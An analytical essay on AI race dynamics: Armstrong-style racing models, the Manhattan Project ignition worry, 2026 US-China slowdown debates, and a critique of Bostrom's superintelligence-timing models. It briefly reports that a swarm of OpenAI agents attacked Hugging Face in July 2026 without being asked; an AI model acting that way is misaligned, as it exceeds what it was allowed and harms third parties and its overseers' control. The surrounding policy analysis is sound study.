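| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
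| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous, because teams will risk more to stop each other. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous too, but can make it safer when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With *μ*, the importance of skill, at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

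More surprisingly, information can increase the risk, because a team that knows it is weak may drop its precautions to catch up, while one that doesn't know has no special reason to gamble. If every team knows everything, the danger comes from close races, since the leader can maintain a safety level equal only to its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80 percent risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 leaves 20 percent.

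Enmity is the part of the model that matters most to the acceleration argument. Advocates of racing often describe a rival's victory as a total loss, and a team that believes them has an enmity of 1 and will take fewer precautions. For two teams with no information, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50 percent. Fear of the larger risk therefore increases the smaller one, so any estimate of *a* in a race has to account for how much the teams fear a rival's victory.

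These percentages are not forecasts. The teams in the model can't leave the race or make agreements, and they all understand how dangerous their AI is. They face no other danger, so slower progress does no harm. Outside the model, Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust between nations. They acknowledge that secrecy, which makes the modelled race safer, would also make trust harder to build.

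### The atomic bomb

The best-known race of this kind began after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would use it to build a weapon, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt. The British physicist James Chadwick, who drafted a government report on the bomb in 1941, recalled realising that spring that the bomb was inevitable because "some country" would put the ideas behind it "into action". He began taking sleeping pills and was still taking them 28 years later, according to the passage reprinted in Faster, Please!

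In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered theorists in Berkeley to study how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to set off the nitrogen around it, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar fear.

Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who was responsible for much of the research, that a bomb might ignite the air or the sea. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The two men agreed that nobody should build the bomb unless the calculations firmly ruled this out. A German victory was much likelier, but Compton considered extinction so much worse that the difference in likelihood didn't justify taking the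 risk. Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, soon found that the reaction couldn't sustain itself, and the work continued.

A more famous version of the story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an article in *The American Weekly* in 1959 based on an interview with Compton. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

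There are good reasons to doubt that anyone used this threshold. Buck was writing 17 years after the meeting, and Compton's own account describes a demand for a firm answer but gives no such figure. Bethe wrote in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because the reaction was impossible. The physicists had compared the energy fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation, and that comparison doesn't produce a probability.

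The fullest public calculation is in LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They found that energy losses would exceed gains at any temperature, so a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely, but they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. The report is dated August 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded, so the scientists who built them had relied on earlier calculations. Their conclusion was only as reliable as the argument behind it, as with any claim that a risk is close to zero.

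The risk that Germany would build a bomb first was much smaller than the Allies believed. By the summer of 1942, German officials had decided against a large industrial effort to build one. The Allies didn't know this until an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg in November 1944. Its scientific leader, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of a German colleague and concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of building one soon. Goudsmit later recalled telling an American officer how wonderful it was that the United States wouldn't need to use its own bomb, and the officer replying that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

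Joseph Rotblat, a scientist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 because his reason for joining was gone. He wrote in 1985 that some colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few for the sake of their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested the first bomb in July and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

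The original argument justified running a risk to prevent Germany from getting the bomb first. Suppose a three in a million risk was worth taking to avoid a 30 percent chance of a German bomb, and nothing else justified it. Once that chance had fallen to 0.3 percent, the same reasoning would have justified a risk of only three in a hundred million. The people in charge had to repeat the comparison with the new figure or find a different argument.

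They had other arguments, including the war with Japan, and any of these might have justified continuing, especially for someone who agreed with Bethe that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. But each had to be weighed against different alternatives, such as a blockade or a demonstration of the bomb, and against the harm to different people. Fear of a German bomb couldn't settle whether to use one against Japanese cities.

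It would have been hard to stop based on the Strasbourg papers alone. They were evidence from one city, and Alsos didn't find the main German reactor until April 1945. That reactor had never sustained a chain reaction. Intelligence about a rival is often late and incomplete, so people who start a race for fear of a rival should decide in advance what evidence would make them stop and who will look for it.

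### The race argument about AI

In the United States, the rival in the AI race is usually China. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge, according to Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. President Trump also rejected a slowdown that month, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks Trump's instinct is correct.

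Aschenbrenner gave a fuller version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. As Faster, Please! summarises it, the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive military advantage, and if China were first, the result might be authoritarian control on a scale he considers an existential threat. But he warns that competition could push countries through the most dangerous stage too quickly. In the earlier example's terms, he takes both the 40 percent risk and the 10 percent risk seriously.

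Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has tried to reconcile the two worries. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that if the United States and China were neck and neck, each would have rational economic and military reasons to keep pushing, and almost nothing would restrain them. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that a leader with a close competitor cuts its precautions. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their large advantage in computing power with export controls on chips.

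A country could also try to slow its rival rather than race it. If chip controls cut the rival's chance of winning to 20 percent and the country stayed careful, the total risk in the example would be 10.4 percent, lower than any figure in the table. The benefit would shrink if the rival responded by building up its own chip industry, or if the controls increased hostility between the two.

Critics question the size of the larger risk. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better AI model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it isn't obvious to him that the United States would still control it. Lowering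 the 40 percent to 20 would reverse the answer even if the rival never responded, since racing would then carry a 12 percent risk and taking care would carry 11.5 percent.

Racing may also help the rival. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. Following is easier than leading because Chinese engineers can train their systems on the outputs of American models, copy proven American methods, or steal secrets. To the extent that this is true, an American company that speeds up also speeds up its Chinese competitors, so racing reduces their chances of getting there first by less than the extra effort would suggest.

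Companies also make the race argument about one another, saying that a careful company that slows down leaves the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic's answer has been to compete at the frontier and show that safe practices can succeed commercially, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race there too. The strategy could still be right if Anthropic's example improves safety by more than its speed reduces it, but judging that requires counting both effects on competitors.

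### Slowing down together

If both sides slow down, neither has to give up its place. An agreement could also make a rival's victory less dangerous, for instance by requiring inspections. If both sides in the example stay careful and the 40 percent falls to 25, the total risk is 14 percent, less than the 16 percent from racing against a rival that never responds.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026)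 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea.

The statement's signatories ask for the means to slow down but don't call for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much they disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

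Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones of the time. But he believes an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

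Amodei proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators much the same access as its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

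If China doesn't slow down too, the American lead limits how much the United States can. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's view that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The estimates in ChinaTalk show how small that lead may be. Suppose American companies reach a dangerous level of capability a year later than they otherwise would have. If Chinese companies keep their present pace, they will get there five or six months before the Americans. If they had been unable to copy American work at all, they would get there a month or two after the Americans. The truth is probably in between, because Chinese companies could still copy some of what a slower leader did.

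ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate alone with less danger to its lead than many people think. Limits on computing power would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. If American companies instead kept new models private for longer while testing them, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the real gap might hold or even widen. But this delay would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the American companies, and that growth is what worries Amodei.

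Unless someone states how large a lead is enough, advocates of increasing the lead first and slowing down later can use that argument against every proposal to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She notes that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people kept describing China as catching up or about to win. The atomic bomb programme also had no agreed point at which the German threat would be small enough to stop.

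In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from AI development depends on what builders and governments do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his proposals for legislation. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Amodei wants the rules to be compulsory because one company that ignored a voluntary agreement could endanger everyone. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

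Governments have moved more cautiously. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. An agreement about military decisions also leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like.

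At a forum in Hong Kong in December, senior Chinese AI figures rejected the calls for a slowdown. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, as saying "Development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Experts whom Qi interviewed see the American calls for pacing as another way to contain China. Amodei's essay gives them some reason to think so, because it calls for both coordination and keeping China as far behind as possible.

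In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib thinks the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

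In the example, the total risk is 14 percent if the rival keeps the agreement and 32.6 percent if it secretly races while the country stays careful. Without an agreement, both race and the risk is 25 percent. The country should therefore sign if it thinks the rival is at least 41 percent likely to comply. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to limit the risk to 28 percent, a 21 percent chance of compliance is enough.

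At present neither country could easily catch the other breaking an agreement. The September announcements included a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents, but by December its status was unclear. Free Press Journal reports no sign of a follow-up meeting on it at the November summit. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the Hong Kong forum that the two governments should first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

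## A full case: Bostrom's argument for early superintelligence

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom mostly sets aside competition and asks when people would want to launch it if they could choose the date. For many of the parameter values he tries, they should develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

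Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He also leaves out what he calls arcane questions, such as whether we live in a simulation. He says the models alone do not support any particular policy, since nobody fully controls the date and attempts to change it have other effects.

Bostrom states the paper's main claim more confidently in the PDF than in the version he posted on the forum LessWrong. In the PDF, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. On LessWrong, he calls this plausible.

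### Surgery, not Russian roulette

Several critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery, because people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die of something else, whereas refusing to play Russian roulette keeps a person safe. His patient has advanced heart disease and may have only months to live without a bypass, but could gain many years of better health if the operation succeeds.

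People will die on the slow path too, as the surgery analogy implies. But a heart patient decides only for himself, and if he dies, his surgeons can learn from the failure before they operate on anyone else. A failed launch of superintelligence could kill everyone at once, including people who would have refused to take the risk.

### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people would have 40 years left on average without it, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

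If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching now is then better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

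If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 percent. But if superintelligence only increased the years people had left from 40 to 60, the limit would fall to 33 percent. That is close to Jones's cutoffs of 26 to 30 percent for risk-averse people and an AI that halves the death rate.

Even someone who doubts the 1,400-year figure can end up with a high limit, because in this model a small chance of a very long life outweighs almost everything else. If a successful superintelligence had only a 10 percent chance of stopping ageing, and would otherwise add 20 years, people could expect 194 years after a successful launch. The limit would then be 79 percent.

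Bostrom adds that these limits apply to the chance of human extinction. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some or all people alive, so he thinks the acceptable chance of building one could be higher, plausibly as high as 100 percent.

### Choosing a date

The next model lets society wait while safety improves. It works like Binder's timing rule, with ordinary deaths in place of the background risk of extinction. If the transition risk falls at a constant rate *α*, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

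(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *α*).

Subtracting *m*₁ accounts for the value of the years people spend waiting. The waiting times in the next table are Bostrom's, and the second column follows from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Best wait if today's risk is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
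| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

The 97 percent limit applies only in the first row, where waiting never makes the technology safer. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, launching immediately is best only when today's risk is below 19 percent. If it falls by half each year, that threshold drops to 3.4 percent. Haggstrom objects that the paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a risk of 95 percent, but in this model that happens only if safety work never reduces the risk.

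As in Binder's model, very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an earlier launch. Suppose today's risk is 20 percent. If it falls by 1 percent of its value each year, a year's wait removes only a fifth of a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of the population dies. If it falls by 99 percent a year, nearly all of the risk is gone within ten months, and waiting longer can reduce it only slightly.

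That 2.5 percent death rate has a large effect on the results. A constant rate has to be 2.5 percent a year to give people an average of 40 more years, but only about 0.75 percent of people actually die each year, because most aren't old yet. People in the model therefore die more than three times as fast as they do today, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is.

The best wait for a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year is roughly ten years, instead of eight months, when calculated with the real death rate, which rises slowly as today's population ages. The mistake doesn't affect the 97 percent figure, which depends only on the average number of years people have left. But most of the paper's later tables use the same mistaken death rate, so many of their waits are probably too short.

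### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

The calculation so far counts a year of life in the thirty-first century as much as next year. Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3 percent. This shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 present years and the 40 years to about 18, so a successful launch is worth less than twice as much as a normal life, instead of 35 times as much.

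He next supposes that life after a launch would be twice as good. Finally, he assumes that each extra year is worth less the more years a person has. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, which suggests that the second 40 years are worth less to them than the first. He uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics, so doubling the amount of life makes it only 67 percent more valuable.

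The next table adds these changes one at a time, with a transition risk that falls by 10 percent a year. The limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

| Model | Launching now beats never launching below | Best wait if today's risk is 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
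| And life twice as good | 72% | none | none | 6.7 years |
| And extra years worth less | 61% | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting alone cuts the original limit by more than half. As before, its effect on timing depends on how much better life would become. At a 50 percent risk, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life would become longer but no better. If life would also become twice as good, the same change shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

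Even an infinitely good future would not justify launching superintelligence immediately at every level of risk. With a 3 percent discount rate and safety improving by 10 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch is about 34 percent. Above that, waiting is better because the improved chance of reaching that future outweighs the delay.

The risk can be high even at the best launch date. In the last row, a technology that starts with a 50 percent risk still has a 20.6 percent chance of killing everyone when it is launched 8.4 years later. If the risk halves each year instead, it is 4.2 percent at the best launch date.

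Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change his results. But he tests only curvatures from 0.15 to 0.35, which come from studies of ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how people would value their thousandth year. With a curvature of 0.9, the original limit of 97 percent would fall to 30 percent, before any discounting.

### A pause once the technology exists

The advice to hurry first and pause later comes from a model in which the pace of safety progress changes. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study theories and weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can examine it, run it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a "safety windfall" then, and slower progress as researchers use up the easier improvements.

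In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI becomes available. It then falls by 25 percent over the next year, by 5 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year from then on. The risk is about 30 percent lower after 3.6 months, 48 percent lower after 1.3 years, and 60 percent lower after 6.3 years.

The next table gives the best pause after AGI becomes available, if the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. The percentages are the risk of launching today.

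| AGI becomes available | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of these pauses end exactly when an assumed period of progress ends, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. The lengths of those periods are guesses, so the table supports the general idea of a pause much better than any particular length. If the useful period with the real system lasted five years instead of one, the best pause could be much longer.

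When people can also bring AGI forward, doing so is often the better choice in the model. Suppose launching today would carry a 20 percent risk and AGI would normally arrive in ten years. Without acceleration, the best plan is to launch after 10.3 years, when the risk is about 8.3 percent. If people could have AGI immediately, the best plan would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch with a risk of about 10.5 percent. That adds about two percentage points of risk but brings the launch forward by nine years.

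This assumes that researchers would gain as much from the real system today as they would after ten years of preparation. They might gain much less if they hadn't yet developed good ways to test it. In the model, an AGI is also harmless until its launch, whereas in Gan's model of an AI company, running existing systems during a pause is dangerous.

Death rates could change during the pause too. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, because AI slightly weaker than AGI might help people make biological weapons or start a major war, while new medicines need long trials. If AGI were available now with a 20 percent risk, doubling the death rate would cut the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months.

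Effective treatments for ageing would strengthen the case for waiting. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it.

### Testing before the launch

The last model adds tests. It assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is, and that its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails a test 30 percent of the time, so researchers can usually identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

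If AGI is available now, the best policy leads to an average wait of 1.4 years when the true risk is 1 percent, 4.9 years when it is 50 percent, and 8.9 years when it is 99 percent. The policy delays even the safest system because the people in charge don't know that it is safe. If AGI arrives in 20 years after steady progress of 10 percent a year, the wait is never more than about five months.

Tests can delay a launch or bring it forward. If safety improves by 5 percent a year in the middle of the pause, the best plan without tests is to wait 3.9 years and launch at an average risk of 22.9 percent. With tests, the average wait rises to about five years and the risk falls to 20.6 percent. If safety improves by 10 percent a year instead, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years. The average risk rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, but people are better off overall because they can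 launch early when the results are good.

Bostrom therefore recommends a policy that responds to evidence, not a fixed date.

### Priority to the worse off

Some moral philosophers give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because old, sick or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average. He gives no table for this argument, so readers can't tell how much earlier the launch should be.

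Giving priority to the worse off can instead favor a later launch, depending on who counts as badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. Young people would then deserve priority because they haven't yet had their seventy years. A failed launch could take those years from them, so the best launch date would be significantly later.

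He rejects this view because he thinks people confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value another year, but much weaker evidence that a person's nine-hundredth year matters as much as a young person's thirtieth.

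### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire:

- The pause comes too early, and people who think it was pointless refuse to pause later, when it would help.
- Badly designed rules add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the real dangers.
- The work continues in secret, or moves to less careful companies and less cooperative countries.
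- An exemption for national security moves AI into military hands, with less openness and a greater risk of a coup.
- Nobody heeds the warnings, no disaster follows, and the people who gave them lose credibility.
- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance, and countries compete harder.
- Countries sign an agreement and then cheat, or come into conflict by accusing one another of cheating.
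- The pause causes a recession, and people become more pessimistic and more hostile to outsiders.
- The world spends longer exposed to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- Governments build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause and become more totalitarian.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, and AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- Some campaigners become violent, and politics becomes too polarized for careful policy.
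- AI companies unite to play down the risks and push safety researchers aside.
- A short pause becomes permanent, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should.

Bostrom compares one way a pause could become permanent to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. A pause could also become permanent if the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, because each new group of leaders would then have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

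The list is useful for checking a proposal, but it doesn't show that pauses usually fail, because Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. Some of them also rule each other out, since a pause can't be enforced so strictly that it leads to totalitarianism and so loosely that everyone cheats. He mentions two possible benefits of an unsuccessful campaign, more money for safety research and better preparation for AGI, but spends much less time looking for benefits than for harms.

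The danger of a pause also depends on who imposes it. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to pause and use up its lead on extra safety work, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government ban or an international prohibition could last longer but would create more of the problems listed.

This creates a problem for his own advice. He says the leading company is only a few months ahead, but many of the pauses in his tables last more than a year. A pause that long would probably require an agreement between companies or governments, so following his advice would carry many of the same dangers. If nobody can arrange the pause at the end, there is also much less reason to hurry at the beginning.

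### Objections and replies

Haggstrom mainly objects that the paper leaves out future generations, even though much of Bostrom's earlier work was about them. On LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit added that people alive today care about more than their own years of life. They may want their children to be happy, or want humanity to continue, or want to live in a world they can understand.

Bostrom replied to Kulveit that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible moral view. He agreed that caring about one's children favours a later launch, but pointed out that caring about one's parents favours an earlier one. Accounting for the wish for humanity to continue would require the analysis he had put off.

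Another commenter, habryka, thought this wasn't enough. He complained that the choice of moral view had largely settled the answer in advance, and that the paper should have put its "central load-bearing assumptions up front". Bostrom asked whether he could have put them further forward than the title, which mentions "existing people". Habryka answered that what matters to existing people includes what they want for the future, which the models leave out.

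They also disagreed about how much people care about the future. Habryka cited climate policy and plans for storing nuclear waste, and said that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if the people alive today would be happy. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens and leave large debts to future generations. Another commenter supported him, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people who were asked directly did not consider extinction uniquely bad.

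Habryka is right that caring less about the future is different from not caring at all. But moderate concern for the future hardly changes the result of the simplest model. Suppose everyone values humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of their own life, and humanity would certainly survive without superintelligence. The limit then falls only from 97 to 94 percent. It would fall to 49 percent if people valued humanity's survival as much as 1,400 more years of their own life.

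People may value 1,400 years of life far less than the model assumes. Haggstrom imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects them to find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. He hasn't surveyed anyone, and people often give poor answers to strange questions. Still, overruling their answers on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests is paternalistic, and he finds that unacceptable when it means taking such a high risk of killing everyone. He also objects that the paper doesn't address consent.

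Habryka also argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. On the paper's figures, a generation should accept any gamble with more than about a 3 percent chance of giving it 1,400-year lives, even if failure would kill everyone. This is a serious problem for using the person-affecting view alone, although it doesn't show that the view deserves no weight.

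Another objection is that some outcomes are worse than death. The models give a failed launch a value of zero, as if everyone died immediately. One commenter thinks a near miss could leave many people in permanent servitude, especially if powerful people controlled the AI. If one failure in ten gave everyone 1,400 years that were as bad as normal years are good, the acceptable risk limit would fall from 97 to 88 percent. If every failure did so, it would fall to 49 percent. The paper mentions that some people might survive a failed launch, but only as a reason to accept more risk.

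Critics also worry about how people will use the paper. Kulveit expects them to quote a technically correct calculation as general support for acceleration. Bostrom replied that this was plausible and that he wasn't especially good at staying "on message". Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of leaving himself room to deny responsibility for recommendations that policymakers may take literally. Haggstrom was especially afraid that the paper would encourage Amodei to go faster, although Amodei called for a slower pace that September.

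### What the paper does with the five premises

Bostrom's paper supports comparability better than it supports the other four premises that advocates usually leave unsaid. It measures both dangers in years of life for the same people, so nobody has to compare a probability with a number of deaths. But the evidence for the two dangers is very unequal. Governments record deaths from disease and old age, while Bostrom doesn't estimate the risk from AI and instead tries values from 1 to 99 percent.

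Bostrom's later models allow the smaller risk to fall during a wait, so his argument doesn't depend on that risk staying the same. But he has no measurements of how quickly it would fall, and the best length of wait depends heavily on that rate.

Bostrom assumes that acceleration removes the larger risk. In his models, the death rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old on the day of a successful launch. He considers a smaller gain of 20 years only when comparing launching now with never launching, so his tables don't show how it would change the best launch date.

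Bostrom sets aside the question of whether the two harms are equally bad. He counts extinction only as the deaths of everyone now alive.

Bostrom replaces the premise that there are only two paths with a choice among many dates. He is much less thorough about ways of saving lives without superintelligence. When a commenter on LessWrong suggested cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later), he agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. His tables show how a lower death rate would change the best length for a pause, but they don't include spending more on ageing research as an option.
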